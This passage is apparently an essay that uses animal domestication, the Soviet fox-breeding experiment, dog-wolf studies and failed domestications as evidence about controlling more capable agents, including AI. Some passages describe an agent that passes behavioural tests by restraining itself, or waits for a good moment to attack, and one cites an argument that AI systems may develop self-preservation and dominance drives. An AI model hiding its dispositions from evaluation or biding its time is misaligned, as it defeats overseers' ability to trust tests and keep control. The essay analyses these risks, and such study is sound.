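# What animal domestication and its failures suggest about controlling more capable agents

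## Control, capability gaps and the comparison with animals

People have kept other animals for thousands of years, including many that can kill them, such as bulls, horses and elephants. To stay safe, people have bred calmer animals, tamed individual ones, used force, given rewards, watched for warning signs, put up barriers, and sometimes banned the keeping of a species altogether. The successes and failures of these methods are evidence about whether a weaker party can reliably control a stronger one. The same question applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems may come to exceed the people who run them in the abilities that control depends on.

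Animal keeping probably provides the largest body of evidence on how methods of control fare as the capability gap grows. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) dates the first relationships we would call domestic to about the last 20,000 years, and reports that humans, livestock and pets now make up 94% of the mass of all mammals on Earth. People have also controlled other people, in prisons and armies and under slavery, but both sides then have similar strength and ability to plan. The differences between people and animals are large and vary by species, so one can see what happens to a method as the gap grows. The record is biased toward successes, because failed attempts left no herd and often no written trace.

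### What control means

A keeper here means the person or institution in charge of an animal. A keeper controls an animal to the extent that it does what the keeper wants, and refrains from what the keeper forbids, even when it is inclined otherwise. If a cat sleeps on a warm sofa only because it likes the sofa, its owner isn't controlling it, even if the owner wants it there. Controlling an animal's circumstances is also different from controlling its conduct. A farmer can decide what a bull eats, where it stands and which cows it meets, and still have no control over what it does when he climbs into the pen.

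A capability gap is a difference in what two agents can do. "More capable" is too coarse a description for most of the cases that follow, so it helps to state the gap separately for three things:

- *Strength* is what each side can physically do to the other, including speed, teeth and tools.
- *Planning* is the ability to choose an action now for the sake of a result several steps later.
- *Knowledge of the other party* is how well each side can predict the other.

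Strength, planning ability and knowledge of the other party often don't go together. An elephant is far stronger than its handler and plans less well, but after ten years together it may know the handler's habits better than a new handler would know the elephant's. Which party is stronger also depends on the situation. A keeper with a rifle on the far side of a ditch has the advantage over an elephant, but loses it when washing the animal's feet.

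### Taming, training and domestication

Taming makes an individual animal tolerate people within its own lifetime. Its offspring don't inherit this tolerance, so people have to tame each of them too. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes taming as a non-heritable change in how an animal releases stress hormones near humans. Training teaches an individual to do particular things, or to refrain from them, usually on a signal. Either can occur without the other. For example, an animal that isn't tame can learn to present a foot through a gap in a fence and still attack anyone who comes through the gate.

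Domestication happens to a population over many generations. Zeder (2015), in *Core questions in domestication research*, describes it as a lasting mutualism in which one species gains significant influence over the reproduction and care of another to secure a more predictable supply of something it wants, while members of the other species do better than those outside the relationship. Some older definitions also counted changes an animal acquires during its own lifetime. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a 2025 scientific opinion on fur farming, excludes these changes because they occur in every captive animal.

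Myanmar's working elephants show how far taming and training can go without domestication. There are about 5,000 of them, and most haul and stack logs. Somenzi, Arantes and colleagues (2026) report in *Population genomic assessment of semi-captive Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) from Myanmar* that a state company, the Myanma Timber Enterprise, owns 2,700 of them. For decades, according to *Faecal Glucocorticoid Metabolites and H/L Ratio Are Related Markers of Stress*, people caught around half of the timber elephants in the wild and tamed them. During the day each elephant works under a mahout, who rides, trains and looks after it. Outside working hours the elephants roam the forest, find their own food and mate with any bulls nearby, including wild ones. *Birth seasonality and calf mortality in a large population of Asian elephants* states that there is "no selective breeding", and *Testosterone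 variation in a semi-captive population of Asian elephants in Myanmar* confirms that people do not manage reproduction, although most of the animals in its sample were born in captivity.

People rarely see work elephants mate, so the pedigrees are complete only on the mothers' side. Somenzi and colleagues used DNA to identify 35 undocumented father-offspring pairs. They also found no significant difference in genetic diversity between wild-born and captive-born animals. An elephant can therefore work under orders from the age of 18 to 55 and still belong to a population that nobody has selectively bred. *The Australian dingo* quotes the geographer Jared Diamond, who calls modern work elephants "just tamed wild individuals".

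A feral pig is the opposite case. Farmers bred its ancestors for a very long time, but no one has tamed the pig or controls it. Lord and colleagues cite an estimate that free-living pigs do 800 million dollars of damage a year in the United States, and such populations thrive despite intensive culling. Since 2025, sources have differed on whether a feral pig counts as domesticated.

Lord and colleagues reject every definition of domestication that rests on human control, because most of the animals we call domestic do not live under it. Between 76% and 83% of all dogs, for example, live outside direct human control. They define domestication as evolution in response to an environment that people create, and they call a population domestic only if it cannot sustain itself anywhere else. By this definition, dogs and bedbugs are domestic, but horses and pigs are not. Brookshire (2025) reports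 in *Dogs. Bedbugs. Corn. They all have this one thing in common* that the problem came up while two of the researchers were writing about the Russian experiment that bred foxes for tameness. The foxes were tame, but nobody could say what test would establish that they were domestic.

Spengler and colleagues reviewed about fifty published definitions of domestication and identified nine conditions, including control and ownership. They kept two, that the change is heritable and that it happens in a population, and they count any such change that results from interaction with humans as domestication. The feral pig therefore stays domesticated however wild it looks, since on their view evolution does not run backwards. Spengler and Oliveira (2026), in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, add an objection that seems right. If "domestic" means unable to survive without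 us, an animal's status depends on which other species live around it. Goldfish in a pond with no pike will probably keep up their numbers, and it would be odd if removing the pike made them wild. Lord and colleagues accept consequences of this kind. They class house cats as domestic in Eurasia but describe self-sustaining populations in the Australian desert, where the cats' natural competitors are missing.

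Some researchers still include control in the definition of domestication. Spengler and colleagues recount a 2022 exchange in which Michael Purugganan did so and Charles Clement replied that domestication does not require control. But both of the 2025 proposals drop it, and neither replaces it with tameness. So the fact that people domesticated a species does not show that they can control it. It also does not show that anyone planned the result. According to Lord and colleagues, red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, came to human settlements for the rice, and more than 500 years passed before chickens became part of the human diet.

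Domestication here means change in a population over many generations while humans influence its care and reproduction. By this definition, feral pigs are domesticated and timber elephants are not, which matches how most people who work with either animal use the word.

### Four situations

Keepers have had three advantages over their animals. They plan better, they can use greater force, usually through tools, and they control the animals' food, space and breeding. Control of food and space depends largely on the other two advantages, because a keeper has to think of building a fence and then make it strong enough to hold the animal. A keeper does not need all three. The Myanmar camps leave feeding and breeding to the elephants, so something other than control of food and breeding must keep them working.

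Different pairings of keeper and agent leave different advantages in place. The table gives strength without tools.

| Pairing | Strength | Planning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shepherd and sheepdog | Keeper ahead | Keeper far ahead |
| Trainer and elephant or killer whale | Keeper far behind | Keeper far ahead |
| Keeper and great ape | Keeper behind | Keeper ahead by a narrower margin |
| People and an AI system that plans better than they do | Depends on what the system can act on | Keeper behind |

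Sheepdogs are weak evidence about controlling a stronger party, because the shepherd can physically restrain the dog if its training fails. Elephants and killer whales are better evidence. A trainer within reach of one cannot overpower it, so any control must come from the trainer's planning or the animal's circumstances. Great apes matter because they are also closer to humans in their ability to plan.

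The last row has no clear animal case. The nearest candidate in the domestication literature is a plant. Spengler and colleagues remark that, seen from the plant's side, maize, wheat and soya have manipulated humans into changing nearly every ecosystem on Earth. Taken literally, this describes plants that cannot plan steering humans, who can, but wheat has no wishes to enforce against ours, and farmers who no longer want to grow it can switch to another crop.

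Several writers have compared AI with kept animals. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, applies domestication to the development of AI in response to Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. Others have proposed domestication as a model for fitting AI agents safely into society. Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI risk, has relayed a less comfortable comparison with people who raise a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee.

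### When a method survives a gap

Most methods of control work on an agent that is weak, confined and easily surprised. The useful test of a method for controlling more capable agents is whether it still works once the agent can overpower the keeper, leave, or anticipate what the keeper will do.

A method of control can hold up in one respect and fail in another. A rope held by hand fails as soon as the animal is stronger than the person holding it. A heavy steel gate still holds a stronger animal, but not one that has learned how the latch works by watching. Bait in a trap depends on the animal not knowing about traps, so it may work only once on each animal. The Myanmar elephants spend their nights in the forest and are back at work afterwards, so the method used to control them seems to work even when they have a chance to leave. Whether it does depends on what brings them back. Habit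 or attachment to a mahout would still bring them back if escape became easier, but a chain on the foot or a mahout who is good at following tracks might not.

The test is about what an agent can do, and a long record without incidents can hide that. If an animal could have killed its keeper on any day for twenty years and never did, that is some evidence that the keeper's method works. But it may also be that the animal has not yet been frightened, in pain or provoked at the wrong moment.

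### Incidents and the contacts behind them

Most records of control failures are counts of deaths or maulings. These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how often such a failure could have happened. Dogs injure more people every year than captive tigers do, but that doesn't make tigers safer pets, because people encounter dogs far more often.

Correcting for hours of contact can make a large difference, as the elephant camps show. *Birth seasonality and calf mortality* reports that the working week in 2010 was three to five days of five to six hours, or about 22 hours. If 1,500 elephants worked such weeks for 40 weeks of the year, there would be 1,500 × 22 × 40, or 1.32 million, hours of close contact. If they killed ten people in that year, a purely illustrative figure, the rate would be one death per 132,000 hours. In an imaginary zoo with three elephants, where a keeper spends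 two hours a day in the same space as each of them, contact would total 2,190 hours a year, so a single death in twenty years would be one per 43,800 hours. In this example, the camps have 200 times as many deaths per year as the zoo, but about a third as many per hour of contact.

Hours are an imperfect denominator too. An hour beside an animal hauling logs carries a different risk from an hour treating its wounds. Keepers also avoid the animals they fear, so a disproportionate share of contact is with calm animals, and the resulting rate makes the method look safer than it is.

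A record with no incidents needs the same care. If every contact carries the same independent chance *p* of an attack, the chance of *n* contacts without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, a rough upper limit on the risk at 95% confidence. A keeper who has entered an enclosure 1,000 times unharmed can therefore rule out only risks much above 3 in 1,000 per visit. At one visit a day, a risk of 3 in 1,000 means about one attack a year.

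Even this modest reassurance holds only if the risk stays constant and each visit is independent of the last. An agent that can wait for a good moment violates both conditions, because until then it has the same record as an agent that would never attack.

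## Breeding for tameness

By breeding from the calmest animals, a keeper can make later generations calmer before anyone has handled them, and so doesn't have to rely on taming each one from scratch. This takes a long time, but unlike a fence, it changes what the animals are inclined to do.

### How selection changes a population

Animals of one species differ in how they react to people, partly because of their genes and partly because of upbringing, health and chance on the day of the test. A breeder scores the animals for tameness, lets only the best scorers mate, and raises their young. The young inherit their parents' genes but not their luck, so on average they score higher than the previous generation as a whole but lower than their own parents. The breeder then repeats the procedure with the young.

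The breeder's equation gives the size of the change:

R = h² × S

*R*, the response, is the change in the average score from one generation to the next. *S*, the selection differential, is the average score of the animals that breed minus the average of the whole population. *h²*, the heritability, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from genetic differences whose effects add together. It includes only these differences because parents pass them on reliably.

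Suppose, for illustration, that foxes' tameness scores follow a bell curve with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. The breeder mates the top 5% of males with the top 20% of females. The top 5% average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and the top 20% average 1.40, so the chosen males average 40.6 and the chosen females 34. The average parent scores 37.3, so *S* is 17.3. If *h²* is 0.35, the response is 0.35 × 17.3, or about 6 points, and the next generation averages 26. If *h²* and the spread of scores stayed the same, ten generations would raise the average to about 81, a score that fewer than one founder in a billion would reach. Selection can therefore produce animals unlike any in the original population without new mutations, because it brings together gene variants that were scattered across many animals.

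Breeding cannot change a trait when either its heritability or the selection differential, *S*, is zero. Fur farmers tried for decades to breed foxes that would reproduce more than once a year, and failed. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) explains that natural selection had left foxes with little or no genetic variation in the timing of reproduction. *S* is zero when the keeper cannot influence which animals mate, as with Myanmar's timber elephants. Breeding also changes a trait only once per generation. Ten generations take about ten years in foxes, but at least 150 years in an animal that first breeds at 15.

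### The farm-fox experiment

The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the best-known attempt to breed for tameness in 1959, at an institute in Novosibirsk. He wanted to explain why many kinds of domestic mammals have features their wild relatives lack, such as white patches, floppy ears, curled tails and more than one breeding season a year. He hypothesised that all of these follow from selection for tolerance of people. The genes that shape behaviour also affect hormones, and hormones affect how the body develops. If he was right, selecting foxes for tameness alone should produce the other features.

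He started with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. According to *Human Social Evolution*, most of these foxes reacted to a gloved hand with fear, aggression or both, while a few were less hostile and more curious.

Trut, who led the work after Belyaev died in 1985, describes the test. When a pup is a month old, an experimenter offers it food by hand while trying to stroke and handle it. The experimenter does this once in a cage and once in an enclosure where the pup can choose to go to other pups instead. The tests continue monthly until the pup is six or seven months old. At sexual maturity, a month or so later, each fox goes into a class:

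| Class | Behaviour towards the experimenter |
| --- | --- |
| III | Flees, or bites when stroked or handled |
| II | Allows petting and handling but shows no friendliness |
| I | Wags its tail and whines |
| IE, the "domesticated elite" | Seeks contact, whimpers for attention, sniffs and licks |

The researchers added the elite class in the sixth generation, when some foxes had passed the top of the original scale. Elite foxes made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. By 1999, after 30 to 35 generations, they made up 70 to 80% of the population. In the years before 1999, the researchers had typically let no more than 4 or 5% of males and about 20% of females breed. Staff did not train the foxes and kept contact with them short, so that any change would reflect breeding.

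To find out how much genes mattered, the team crossed foxes of different temperaments, swapped newborns between mothers, and transplanted embryos. They attributed about 35% of the variation in the foxes' defensive reactions to genes. The example above uses this figure for *h²*, but the true value may be lower because the equation counts only genetic effects that add together, and some don't.

Later progress was much slower than the equation implies. If the classes are divisions of a bell curve of friendliness, a rise in the elite share from 18% to 35% means the average moved about half a standard deviation in ten generations. That is 0.05 per generation, compared with 0.6 in the example. Perhaps selection had used up much of the useful variation by then, or the breeders were less strict in earlier years. They also brought in foxes from commercial farms to avoid inbreeding, which would have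 diluted the result.

Selection changed the foxes' development and hormones as well as their behaviour in the test. Ordinary farm pups begin to show fear at six weeks, but the selected pups did so at nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to get used to people. After 12 generations the level of stress hormones in their blood had fallen to slightly more than half that of a control group, and after 28 to 30 generations it had halved again. This is good evidence that the foxes really were less afraid. Several also escaped for days at a time and all of them came back, but this is weaker evidence of attachment because, as Trut remarks, they probably couldn't have survived in the wild.

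In 1970 the institute began a second line, bred for aggression. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* (Johnson, Wittgenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains that the researchers wanted to preserve this behaviour for study because commercial farms usually get rid of very aggressive foxes. They chose breeding animals by how far away a person was when the caged fox turned hostile and by how intensely it reacted. Farm foxes not deliberately selected for behaviour served as a third group for comparison. By 2015 there were about 300 breeding animals in the tame line and 150 in the aggressive one.

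Geneticists used both lines to look for the genes involved. They crossed tame foxes with aggressive ones, bred the offspring with each other, and used video to score the resulting generation on 98 behavioural traits. This pointed to several regions of the genome. Johnson and colleagues then compared 48,294 DNA markers in 20 tame and 20 aggressive foxes. The two lines differed significantly at 68 markers, three of which lay in a region of chromosome 14 that the crosses had already linked to behaviour. Johnson and colleagues also argue that the fast change in the first ten generations came from gene variants that the founders already carried.

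Later work used a four-minute test, according to the University of Illinois. A handler stands by the enclosure for a minute, holds the door open for another, reaches toward the fox for a third, then shuts the door and stands there for a fourth. The tamest foxes still clamour for attention in the last minute, and this group has a version of the gene SorCS1 that is absent from the aggressive line. Anna Kukekova, one of the geneticists, warned against overstating the finding, because "tameness isn't associated with a single gene". The breeding had reached 58 generations by early 2017, according to Trut in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*.

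### The founding foxes and the domestication syndrome

Biologists use the term "domestication syndrome" for the features that Belyaev wanted to explain. His foxes seemed to confirm that selecting for tameness produces the syndrome. White markings appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and rolled tails, and shorter legs and tails appeared after 15 to 20 generations. However, most of these traits stayed rare, with frequencies ranging from a few foxes per hundred to a few per ten thousand.

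Trut said in 1999 that the experiment's founding foxes came from fur farms and were already tamer than wild foxes, though popular accounts often say the experiment began with wild ones. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the stock further back, to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada. Early attempts to farm foxes there failed because most of the animals would not breed in captivity and females often ate their young. The first successful farm opened in 1887, and its owners selected for both appearance and behaviour. In 1928 Leo Frank, a fur trade promoter who had been photographed in 1922 holding one of his foxes in his arms, supplied 65 pairs to start the Russian industry. The maternally inherited DNA of 24 foxes from the experiment was all of Canadian origin.

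The ten generations that turned frightened foxes into friendly ones therefore came after about seventy years of breeding on farms. This history also weakens the case for a domestication syndrome. Lord and colleagues argue that a trait belongs to the syndrome only if it appears or quickly becomes more common when selection for tameness begins, is significantly more common in the selected population, and is associated with tameness in individual animals. No trait reported in the foxes met all three conditions in any species they examined. White patches occurred in 12% of the tame line and 1% of the unselected line, but Canadian breeders had already selected for them. Ears that stayed floppy past three weeks occurred in 0.23% of tame foxes and 0.17% of unselected ones. With so few founders, chance alone could produce differences like these. The fox researchers also knew which traits they were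 looking for, and might have unconsciously judged foxes with white patches to be tamer.

Skull measurements support the criticism. In *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021) measured 73 skulls from wild foxes and two farmed groups, one selected for tameness and one unselected. The wild foxes differed in skull shape from either farmed group about three times as much as the farmed groups differed from each other. Most of the change therefore happened before or apart from the selection for tameness, so one can't reliably tell from a skull how docile the animal was.

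*The “Domestication Syndrome” in Mammals* (Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch, 2014) proposed a mechanism that could explain the syndrome, if it is real. It involves the neural crest, a group of stem cells that forms along the back of the early embryo. These cells migrate through the body and become pigment cells, parts of the skull and jaws, the precursors of teeth, and the inner part of the adrenal glands, which help produce the response to fear and stress. Selecting tame animals would favour those with smaller or less active adrenal glands. In some of these animals, the glands would be less active because fewer neural crest cells reached them, and fewer would reach other parts of the body too. White patches would appear on the paws, belly and face, where the cells have furthest to travel, and the jaws and ears would also change. On this account, many genes contribute, each with a moderate effect.

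There is little direct evidence for the neural crest hypothesis. Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, point out that it requires single gene variants that affect several domestic traits at once, and that nobody has shown that the variants selected in domestication do this. In crosses between chickens, the genes for different domestic traits at first seemed to sit in the same places, but more generations of crossing showed that they were separate genes lying close together. Genome scans often find signs of selection near genes active in the neural crest, but those genes have many other functions in the embryo.

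Johnsson and colleagues reject this mechanism but still think domesticated species share a core of changes in tameness, colour, and the size and composition of the body and brain, although the direction of change varies between species. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply to the 2019 critique, accepts some of the critique's points about the foxes' origins but calls its three conditions too restrictive. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* proposes that the common changes result from domestication's effects on reproduction.

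Researchers still disagree about the syndrome. *WBSCR Locus*, a 2025 review, attributes it to neural crest cells. *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci*, also from 2025, links selection for tameness in the chicken's ancestor to parts of the genome associated with brain changes under domestication. As late as October 2026, *Why Anthropologists Should Study Dogs* describes foxes that were bred for reduced aggression and then developed other traits of the syndrome, a sequence that the Canadian records call into question. Neither side disputes that selection made the foxes friendlier. For a keeper, the disagreement mostly affects whether appearance is a guide to temperament, and at present it seems a poor one.

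### What the breeders selected

The breeders wanted tame foxes, but they selected for high scores on a particular test, in which a person with food tried only to touch the fox. Johnson and colleagues describe two stages of selection. The breeders first removed fearful and aggressive animals, which produced foxes that put up with people. They then chose the friendliest of those that remained, which produced foxes that like people.

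A fox that likes people doesn't necessarily want what they want. When Trut's team tested elite pups in groups, the pups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler's attention, though the handler presumably didn't want them to fight. The test also doesn't show whether an elite fox would give up food or leave a hen alone if a person asked it to.

Evidence from other species suggests that breeding for tameness leaves most of an animal's own wants in place. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* reports that domestication typically changes how easily a behaviour is triggered, but rarely changes the behaviour itself. Domestic pigs are less vigilant than wild boar but are still strongly motivated to build nests. When researchers bred red junglefowl for reduced fear of people, the birds became calmer and explored less, but wanted to perch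 and dust-bathe as much as before. Selection can still have side effects on behaviour. Oscarsson, Gjøen and Jensen (2025), in *Selection for tameness alters play-like behaviour in red junglefowl*, found that after 14 generations the chicks of a low-fear line played more than those of a high-fear line.

Even when breeders define tameness narrowly, some of what they score as temperament may come from something else, such as gut bacteria. *Increased abundance of Limosilactobacillus reuteri in the gut* (2026) describes mice bred for "active tameness", the motivation to approach a human hand. The trait's heritability was low, so the researchers looked for other causes. They found that the tame mice carried more of one gut bacterium, and when they gave a strain of it to unselected mice, those mice also became more inclined to approach a hand.

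An extension of the breeder's equation predicts how a trait that nobody tests will change. If the tested and untested traits are equally heritable and both are measured in standard deviations, the untested trait changes by *r* times as much as the tested one. Here *r* is the genetic correlation, the degree to which the same inherited differences affect both traits. In the earlier example, the test score rose by 0.6 standard deviations per generation. If *r* between friendliness in the test and willingness to give up food were 0.3, again an invented figure, willingness to give up food would rise by only 0.18. If *r* were zero, selecting for friendliness would never improve it. The fox experiment provides little evidence about *r* for the situations in which a keeper most needs control, because the foxes rarely faced them.

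### Dogs and wolves raised alike

Dogs have a much longer history of selection, and people have wanted more from them than friendliness. To separate what dogs inherit from what they learn, researchers have raised wolves and dogs the same way and compared them.

Ujfalussy, Virányi and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the tractability of young hand-raised wolves (Canis lupus) and dogs*, tested 16 wolf pups and 11 mongrel puppies, all hand-raised, at various ages between 3 and 24 weeks. When the reward was food, the wolves did about as well as the dogs at coming when called and at sitting on request, though they were slower at some ages. They also accepted a muzzle about as easily. The two groups differed most clearly when an experimenter threw a paper ball. The dogs brought it back more often, and four of the 16 wolves, but none of the dogs, growled, snapped or showed other aggression when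 the experimenter tried to take it.

The researchers suggest that wolves resist people mainly when a person comes between them and something they want. If so, a test without such a conflict would miss most of the difference between a wolf and a dog. Twelve puppies raised by their mothers did as well as the hand-raised dogs at fetching and coming when called, so this obedience in dogs doesn't seem to depend on intensive handling.

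The samples are small, and some of the wolves had moved into a group before the later tests. Ujfalussy and colleagues also note that people have probably been selecting wolves for fear and avoidance since domestication began. Modern wolves are therefore a poor stand-in for the ancestor of dogs, and comparing dogs with them may exaggerate the effects of domestication.

Studies disagree about whether dogs follow human cues better than wolves do. In *The effects of domestication and ontogeny on cognition in dogs and wolves*, wolves, pack dogs and pet dogs were equally good at using a person's communicative cues to find hidden food. *Response to Hansen Wheat et al* (2023) reports that young dog puppies followed human gestures better than wolf puppies that had had more human contact. Temperament may account for part of this disagreement, because a wolf that is struggling will miss a gesture it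 could have followed. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* (Gácsi, Gyoöri and colleagues, 2009) found that wolves took longer to make eye contact with the person pointing and struggled more with their handler, and that wolf pups bit the handler more. But the 2023 response argues that willingness to approach a stranger doesn't explain the dog puppies' advantage, and that its data can't separate the effect of temperament from that of species.

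Attachment shows a similar pattern. *Differences in greeting behaviour towards humans with varying levels of familiarity* describes an experiment with wolves and dogs, each raised in a foster parent's home. At 16 weeks, the dogs greeted their owner differently from a stranger, but the wolves did not. Another team found that wolf pups aged three to seven weeks did respond differently to their carer, and suggested that domestication made this early ability persist into adulthood. The later onset of fear in the tame foxes may be a change of the same kind.

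Dogs seem to have inherited a readiness to follow people in particular, rather than a general tendency to cooperate. *A task-experienced partner does not help dogs be as successful as wolves* reports that when two animals have to pull on strings together to get food, dogs do worse than wolves, even with an experienced partner. A readiness to follow people is closer to what a keeper wants than the friendliness of the foxes, but it took thousands of years to produce and is still incomplete, since dogs sometimes kill people.

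### What breeding requires of the keeper

Breeding for tameness depends mainly on controlling reproduction, and the keeper must have that control before the animals become tame. In Novosibirsk, the team had this control because it kept the animals in cages. Control is harder to get with some species. Trut reports that only eight of the 50 wild river otters the team caught contributed to the next generation, and the otter experiment eventually stopped. A breeder must also exclude most animals from breeding in every generation. The institute culled foxes and sold the pelts, and for years these sales covered most of its costs.

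The keeper also has to plan beyond the lifetime of any one animal. Belyaev died 26 years into his experiment, and it continued because an institute had taken it on. When money ran short in the late 1990s, the staff had to cut the herd from 700 foxes to 100. *A Principal Components Analysis and Functional Annotation of Differentially Expressed Genes* attributes the rarity of similar experiments to the time they take, since adaptation to captivity can be detected in the genes only after several dozen generations.

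Finally, the test has to measure the animal's real disposition. A month-old fox pup doesn't know that its reaction to a hand will decide whether it breeds, so it has no reason to hide an urge to bite. If some foxes could recognise the test and restrain themselves until it was over, the breeders would keep those foxes along with the gentle ones. Scores would keep rising, but *r*, the correlation between the score and behaviour outside the test, would fall. The breeders could then be selecting for skill at passing the test, and they couldn't tell from the scores alone.

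## Species that resisted domestication and domestic animals that still kill

People have domesticated very few large animals, and those few still kill some of their keepers every year. Selective breeding made farm foxes friendly within a few decades, but it may not work on every species. A species may have stayed wild because nobody could make it manageable, or it may have been manageable but less useful than cattle or horses.

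### Galton's and Diamond's conditions

The scientist Francis Galton thought that most animals were by nature unsuitable for domestication. His 1863 paper, *The First Steps Towards the Domestication of Animals*, gathered travellers' reports of people rearing young wild animals, including moose that followed their owner's canoe along the riverbank and bear cubs that women suckled. People had presumably done this in many camps for thousands of years, so Galton concluded that every species had already had a chance to be domesticated, and that those still wild must lack some necessary quality.

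By 1865, Galton had settled on six conditions for domestication in *Domestication of Animals*: an animal must be hardy, have an inborn liking for people, love comfort, be useful, breed freely and be easy to tend. By love of comfort, he meant that an animal that fled after a beating would come back because it would find life in the wild even harder. The 1863 list included being gregarious instead of being easy to tend, because a frightened herd runs off together and a herder can recover all of it at once.

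Jared Diamond gave the best-known modern version in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). He counted 148 species of large, mainly plant-eating land mammals, of which people had domesticated 14. He argued that a species can be domesticated only if it meets all six of the following conditions.

| Condition | Why it matters | Animals said to fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diet | The keeper has to feed it cheaply | Large meat-eaters |
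| Growth rate | It should be useful before it has cost too much | Elephants |
| Breeding in captivity | Without it the keeper cannot select | Cheetahs |
| Temperament | Adults must be safe to handle | Zebras, African buffalo |
| Tendency to panic | Animals that bolt injure themselves in pens | Gazelles |
| Social structure | Herd animals tolerate crowding and follow a leader | Antelopes that defend territories when breeding |

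Cheetahs were never domesticated, even though they are easy to tame. The ancient Egyptians prized them as pets, but according to Live Science's *Why Can't All Animals Be Domesticated?*, cheetahs won't breed without an elaborate courtship that includes running together over long distances.

Both men wrote their conditions knowing which species people had domesticated. If failing one condition out of six is enough to rule out a species, it is easy to find a fault in any animal that is still wild. A fair test would also score the wild ancestors of farm animals, and the aurochs, the ancestor of cattle, might well fail. Julius Caesar wrote that people could not tame aurochs even when they caught them very young. Nobody can check this now, because the last one died in a Polish park in 1627, according to Woodford's *Wild Relatives of Domestic Livestock & Some Suggestions for New Domesticants*.

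Foxes are a fairer test of Galton's prediction because people domesticated them after he made it. When he reprinted his essay in 1883, Galton held that people had long since domesticated every suitable species. The first successful fox farm opened four years later, even though foxes eat meat, don't live in herds and at first rarely bred in captivity. Farmers kept trying because the pelts were so valuable.

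The evidence on panic is mixed. *Game domestication for animal production in Kenya* (King, Heath and Hill, 1977) describes catching wild buffalo, eland, oryx and gazelles and moving them from small, dark, padded cells into larger and larger enclosures. Seven weeks after capture, the animals were grazing in a 40-hectare paddock. The buffalo, eland and oryx later grazed thousands of unfenced hectares, watched by herdsmen. The gazelles kept injuring themselves, as Diamond's condition predicts. But Indonesia's domestic Bali cattle also panic easily and run into fences. Woodford adds that without close human contact these cattle may revert to the wild within three or four months.

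The Kenyan buffalo also fit poorly with the condition on temperament, since people herded them even though Live Science describes the species as unpredictable and highly dangerous. King and colleagues call their work domestication, but it was taming, because they had caught the animals in the wild. It shows that people can herd African buffalo, but not whether a bred population would be safe.

### Zebras, elephants and reindeer

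Zebras are the usual example of an animal people could not domesticate. Diamond, quoted in Econlib (2005), describes how South Africans tried them as draught animals in the nineteenth century and how Lord Walter Rothschild drove a zebra-drawn carriage through London. But zebras become dangerous as they grow older and tend to bite people and not let go. Galton also called them unmanageable in *Inquiries into Human Faculty*, though he conceded that Boer farmers sometimes broke them to harness with partial success.

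These attempts are good evidence that zebras are hard to tame and train, but weak evidence about whether they can be domesticated, because the farmers harnessed individual animals rather than breeding from the calmest. At roughly five years a generation, ten generations of selection would have taken fifty years, and a farmer who needed a working animal soon could buy a mule. The zebra's one real attraction was its resistance to some of the diseases that killed horses in Africa, but this evidently wasn't enough to make anyone pay for fifty years of breeding.

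PBS's *Guns Germs & Steel* attributes the zebra's temperament to its evolution among lions, hyenas and other predators. This can't be the whole explanation, because the donkey descends from the African wild ass, which also evolved among large African predators.

The main obstacle to domesticating elephants is cost. Live Science reports that an elephant takes 15 years to reach adult size, and a keeper who breeds one has to feed it for much of that time before it can do a full day's work. Catching a partly grown wild elephant avoids most of this expense, which probably explains why Myanmar's timber camps relied on capture for so long.

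Nobody seems to have been taming African elephants in Galton's day, which he put down to circumstances rather than the animals' temperament. He thought they were too scarce, that most of the country was too open for the stockades used to trap elephants in Ceylon, and that people living on grassland couldn't feed one. In the early twentieth century, the Belgian administration in the Congo did train some African elephants for farm work. African and Asian elephants seem to differ more in whether taming them was worth the trouble than in whether people can tame them.

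Reindeer herding suggests that people will keep animals that are hard to tend when they have no alternative. By Galton's own account, the Sámi of northern Scandinavia had to lasso even fairly tame reindeer to milk them, and followed the herds between the mountains and the sea because they couldn't lead them. The United Nations' food agency, FAO, calls reindeer farming the only profitable kind of animal production in the far north of the Soviet Union. People in North America never domesticated the same species.

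### Moose and eland

Diamond objects to this economic explanation because modern scientists have also tried to domesticate the eland, elk, moose, musk ox, zebra and American bison. He says these well-organised projects, in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, had very limited success. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, came to doubt this argument because of Diamond's own history of maize. Maize took centuries or millennia of cultivation to become a productive crop, so a few decades of failure with an animal may be weak evidence that it can't be domesticated.

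The Soviet moose project lasted long enough to show why moose are hard to domesticate. It began in 1949 with 14 tame moose in a nature reserve at the foot of the Urals, and aimed to produce a farm animal suited to the northern forest. Staff took calves from their mothers within five days of birth and bottle-fed them, and the calves then followed whoever fed them. Yazan and Knorre, in *Domesticating Elk in a Russian National Park*, reported in 1964 that the herd had reached its third and fourth generations. The cows came back from the forest punctually for milking, and the best gave 430 litres in a season. A moose could also pull a 500 kg load on a sled. Yazan and Knorre concluded that their moose already met every demand people make of a domestic animal.

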